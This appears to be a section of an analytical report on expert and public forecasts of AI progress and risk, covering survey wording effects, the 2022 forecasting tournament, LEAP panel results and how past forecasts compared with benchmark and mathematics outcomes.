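Members of the public have no special knowledge of AI, but they will decide whether to use AI companions, trust AI doctors and vote for restrictions. The people on LEAP's public panel are unusually willing to complete long online studies, and reweighting can't correct for that.

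It makes sense to trust engineers more on what AI will be able to do in 2030 than on how it will affect wages in 2045, and to trust economists more on wages in 2045 than on AI's abilities in 2030. LEAP's headline figures don't reflect this, because every profession has the same weight on every question. Readers can partly adjust for this where the institute publishes results by profession.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

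For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could contact who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of these roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 replied between October 5 and 24. To check the effects of wording, the researchers randomly gave different people different versions of a question.

Everyone who reached the end of the survey had seen two kinds of question about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and each respondent saw one of three wordings.

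| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

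The third row shouldn't be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more pessimistic by chance. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than the doubled median suggests, since the mean was only a fifth higher. Many people answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a modest shift can move the median from one to the other.

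The last row comes from a question that offered five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports mean answers of 23% for extremely good, 29% for good on balance, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad on balance and 9% for extremely bad. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

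Critics have objected that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15% and defends the result with several checks. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to take part but gave higher risk estimates, so their lower participation would have made the results less alarming. Finally, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

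That last check is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result. But it also makes the 5% harder to treat as expert knowledge, because some respondents couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject. The survey best supports the claim that some people who work on AI are worried about it, and is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

The researchers' views are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but had listed none on its blog by January 2026. Around then, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 round as the latest large survey of its kind.

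### Two questions that should have the same answer

The wording of the survey's questions had its most striking effect on the dates researchers forecast. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and asked others the same question about every *occupation* (full automation of labour).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
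|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three surveys, respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about a lifetime after they can do every task better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates shouldn't be that far apart.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption,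 which may have made those dates a little earlier.

Some respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing workers, forgetting that both questions told them to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. Even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question excludes.

Quoting only one of these dates can mislead, because a writer can pick 2047 to claim that researchers expect human-level AI in about 20 years, or 2116 to claim that they expect it next century. LEAP's definition of AGI mentions both tasks and occupations, so we don't know which its panellists had in mind.

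The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers were given fixed probabilities and supplied years, for example the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely. The other half were given fixed years and supplied probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

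LEAP asked experts for the year when the chance of AGI would reach fixed levels, the form of question that produced earlier dates in all three surveys. If it had instead asked for the chance of AGI by a given year, the median expert might well have given less than 25% for 2039 and less than 50% for 2050.

Background information given with a question can also change the answers. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told panellists that the current figure was about 2%, which came from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft implied about 4.1%. The experts' median forecast was 18%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold rise would have said 37% if given the newer figure, while one who estimated the 2030 level directly would still have said 18%.

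Even precise definitions leave some room for interpretation. LEAP dropped one question about AI in schools because so many panellists had misunderstood it. In a question on the Millennium Prize Problems, respondents who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as "substantial assistance", while those who gave low forecasts read the phrase more strictly.

### Spreading probability over the categories on offer

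People who divide 100% among a list of options tend to give something to each one. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed how strong this tendency can be by asking people why a car might fail to start. One group saw six specific kinds of cause plus "all other problems", and gave the last option 7.8%. Another group saw the list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have received 46.8% based on the first group's answers, but the second group gave it only 14%. Most of the probability that the first group had given to the three removed causes went to the causes still on the list.

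This matters for LEAP's impact scale, which has six levels, and for the Delphi study's severity scale, which has five. A person with no opinion might divide 100% evenly among the levels. On the impact scale, that would put 33% on the top two levels, close to the experts' 35%. On the severity scale, it would put 20% on catastrophic harm, close to the Delphi panel's highest figure of 21.5%.

The experts weren't just dividing the points evenly. LEAP's panellists gave level 8 more than three times as many points as level 10, and the Delphi panel's figures varied a good deal from risk to risk. In 2023, AI researchers also had five outcomes to choose from, and they gave the worst one a mean of 9%, well below an even share of 20%.

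A partial pull towards an even split could still distort the small figures. Suppose people's answers are three-quarters their real opinion and one-quarter an even split. On a five-level scale, an even split puts 20% on each level, so someone who thinks a catastrophe impossible would report 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 5%, and someone who believes the chance is 2% would report 6.5%. If the Delphi study's experts answered this way, its finding that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with sensible precautions would be much less alarming.

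On LEAP's six-level scale, the same pull would turn a real belief of about 9% in a level 10 event into the reported 11%. The one-quarter used in these calculations is invented, and nobody has measured the true figure for either panel. Researchers could easily test for the pull by giving half of a panel a scale with levels 9 and 10 merged. If that half gave the merged level a lower probability than the other half gave levels 9 and 10 combined, the number of options would be affecting the answers.

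### Percentages and odds

The format in which people give their answer can affect estimates of very small risks more than anything else in the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who filled in the blank in "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

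With 8 billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second implies about 530 deaths. A government that believed the first answer would treat extinction as its most urgent problem, but if it believed the second, it would be right to worry more about road safety.

The people who answered with odds also saw the odds of some other unlikely events for comparison, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the two medians probably don't both describe a settled opinion. Someone filling in a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest number available and write 5% to mean "unlikely". AI Impacts acknowledges that this could have happened in its own survey, and that a researcher who wrote 5% might have meant something far smaller. A list of very rare events may in turn lead people to pick a place on it without considering whether extinction is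 that unlikely.

LEAP's panellists seem less likely to make this mistake. Their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress was 0.08%, so at least half of them gave answers well below 1%. But we don't know whether they would have given the equivalent odds, 1 in 1,250, if LEAP had asked for odds. Murphy and colleagues have already tested different default answers and orders of options on the panel, and they plan to test wording too. The questions about catastrophes would be good ones to test first, because a change of format that hardly moves a forecast of 18% could change one of 0.08% by a factor of a thousand.

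## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Differences in recruitment and wording can explain why two panels disagree, but we need outcomes to judge which was closer. We know few outcomes so far, because most of the questions that matter here concern 2040 or later. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament, a few yearly contests, and the LEAP questions with the nearest dates.

### How to score a forecast

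We compare forecasters over several questions by averaging their Brier scores (the squared errors). A lower average is better. In this invented example, only the first of three events happens.

| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
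| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.22 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events, but one confident mistake gives her the worse score. Her score is only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule. The penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome, at a rate that can depend on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. For a 25th percentile, the penalty per unit is three times as large when the outcome is below the forecast as when it is above. A forecaster therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true 25th percentile. For a median, the penalty per unit is the same in both directions.

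If AI does something to which a panel gave a 10% chance, the panel wasn't necessarily wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. The result favours a rival who said 50% by only 5 to 1, which may not outweigh other reasons for trusting the panel. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence against a panel. Outcomes should land above a good panel's median about half the time, so ten independent outcomes would all land above it only once in 1,024 tries. But AI results are rarely independent. If one new training method pushes scores on ten benchmarks above the panel's medians, the ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

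### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, 32 of them in AI and the others in biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first answered alone, then joined online groups made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and later debated with the other group. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The prizes for accuracy covered the questions about 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rewards for persuasion went to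 written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The groups were far apart on AI when the tournament ended.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figures are about six and eight times the superforecasters'. Months of debate did little to close the gap, although both sides had money at stake. Some participants later blamed fatigue, because the two groups met only after months of work. Others thought comment threads were a poor place to argue about something so complicated.

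The experts weren't typical of people who work on AI, either. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. LEAP's experts, who were recruited more broadly, later gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, which is between the two groups' estimates.

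### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved, since any exact score would have had a tiny probability.

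| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'. If they all depended on the same advance, the chance could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true chances are somewhere between these extremes. Either way, the results favour the experts on AI by at least 3.7 to 1.

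Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that performance on tests such as MATH landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". They add that professional superforecasters missed by the widest margins and kept underestimating progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that the predictions were too low, but ranks the experts below the forecasters. It's safer to conclude that both groups' predictions were too low than to rank them.

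Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, though, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. The results on climate technology may partly explain why an advantage on AI didn't show up in the total.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
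|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Here too the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were further from the truth. The experts may have expected more from technology in general rather than understood AI better, and so been more accurate only where technology advanced quickly. With so few questions, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

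Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

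*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, had already raised this problem. It cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but suggests that AI experts might do better because many trends in computing are regular and could inform their forecasts.

These scores don't help a reader choose between 0.38% and 3% for extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy in forecasts up to 2024 and their estimates of risks up to 2100, and none was statistically significant. Short-run and long-run forecasts may need different skills, or 38 questions, few of them about AI, may be too weak a test.

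### Two Millennium problems in fifteen months

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million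 lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran several such checks within a day, and the proof passed.

The panel underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics, but its 10% forecast may still score well. Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the question resolves as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution with enough help from AI. Clay considers a problem solved only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028, so on a strict reading the 2027 question will resolve as "no".

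Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who is also one of LEAP's researchers, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the two-year rule let him put his forecast for 2027 at 2%, although he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", his Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. If it resolves as "yes", his will be 0.96 and the median expert's will be 0.81.

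The question could still resolve "yes", because LEAP's rules ask for credible reports of a solution and don't mention the prize or the waiting period. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but predicts that people will have to work hard to understand the proof. The institute that runs LEAP will have to decide whether statements like these are enough for a "yes".

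Even the 2030 question could still resolve "no" on the strict reading. Clay took seven years after publication to decide to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier. The same delay would put the decision on Navier–Stokes in 2033.

This makes the 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. An expert who thought a proof by 2028 was as likely as not might still have answered 20% because Clay is slow, while another, who was wrong about AI, might have answered 20% because it seemed too weak. Mayland suspected that the question's detailed terms were lowering other people's answers, or that they hadn't heard Demis Hassabis say in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, though a rival solved one first. One accurate forecast is a reason not to dismiss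 everything the heads of AI companies say as salesmanship, but it doesn't make them reliable forecasters.

LEAP's experts weren't the only people surprised. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. It required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude quickly gave up when a team at Anthropic first told it to try the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It seems harsh to blame outsiders for missing the result a year ahead when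 people with access to the model didn't foresee it a week ahead.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

LEAP's benchmark forecasts don't have the same problem with small print, and they have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

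That miss is smaller than it sounds. The set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems that AI models could already solve. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because LEAP will count a result of at least 33%.

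FrontierMath contains research-style problems that can take specialists days. The best score was 19% in April 2025, and the median expert expected 75% by the start of 2031. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best score of 40.7% by the end of 2025, which is almost 40% of the expected gain in an eighth of the time. Progress could slow, because the last problems on a test are usually the hardest. But after the proofs of 2026, it would be surprising if AI took until 2031 to reach 75%.

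The time-horizon forecasts need more careful interpretation. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026, the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and saw a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

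The experts' two medians imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, while reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 means doubling only about every 39 months after that. The experts may have expected progress to slow abruptly, or they may have answered the second question without extending the trend implied by the first.

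In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the forecast of 3.4 hours, because it is a horizon at 50% success and comes from a new, harder set of tasks. If a model's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, 27 hours would correspond to 5.4 hours. Alternatively, if the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since the Mythos result, it would have passed eight hours in October. These are calculations rather than measurements, but both suggest that the forecast for 2026 was too low. The second also suggests that the forecast for 2030 may already be out of date.

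### Forecasts that were too high

A different panel shows that people don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's report covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
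|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were nearly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench. They overestimated public concern threefold and expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so here too short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run view was better.

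Most of LEAP's questions about adoption, investment and jobs come due at the end of 2027 or later. The robotaxi question will be a good test of whether experts expect too much. Robotaxis provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. Reaching 7.3% by 2027 would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thinks the others gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. If he is right, the same experts who underestimated progress in mathematics will have overestimated the growth of robotaxis.

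### What the record implies for 2040

People who think forecasts of AI's impact should be higher can argue that forecasters were too low in 2021, in 2022 and again in LEAP, even though earlier misses should have warned them. The underestimates included revenue as well as test results, and revenue is a sign that customers find AI useful. LEAP's latest impact forecasts were also made in spring 2026, before either Millennium proof. A panel that has learned from its record should now expect more capable AI by 2040 than it did then, and more capable AI makes a large impact more likely.

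How much the proofs raise a forecast of AI's impact depends on the forecaster's view of bottlenecks. Suppose a forecaster gives extremely capable AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of mattering as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040 if that happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. If the proofs persuade her to raise the chance of arrival to 50%, her overall forecast rises to 40%. Someone who expects bottlenecks might lower the 60% to 30%, and the same change in the chance of arrival would then raise his overall forecast only from 23% to 25%.

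The case against revising the impact forecasts is that the misses come from an unusual kind of task. Computers can check a proof or a program automatically, which they can't do for a hospital reorganisation. This makes it easier to train AI on proofs and programs, and to run thousands of agents on a problem until one succeeds. The tournament's climate forecasts are a reason for caution about technologies that people have to build and pay for at scale, and progress in robotics may resemble progress in carbon capture more than progress in mathematics. A few advances in training also probably explain most of the misses, so the misses are not independent. Finally, an error of several years in the date of a mathematical result matters less for 2040 than for 2027, because optimists and sceptics had already factored in the milestones they both expected by 2035.

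The first case seems stronger for capability, and the second seems stronger for how much to adjust forecasts of impact. Some increase in those forecasts is hard to avoid unless better AI makes no difference to society, but nothing in the record shows that the increase should be large.

Forecasts of catastrophe have no track record that could be used to adjust them. If one panel gives a disaster a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 3%, and nothing happens, the outcome favours the first panel by only 1.03 to 1. Even decades without a disaster would barely show which panel was more accurate, and a disaster would settle the question too late to be useful. Forecasters do have a short record on dangerous capabilities, and it isn't reassuring. The panel in Epoch AI's report gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from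 its models from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and the models met the standard for "high". Faster progress should also raise LEAP's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe somewhat, because its experts see more danger if progress is rapid. But that adjustment relies on their estimates for each speed of progress, which nobody has tested.

The next large batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.
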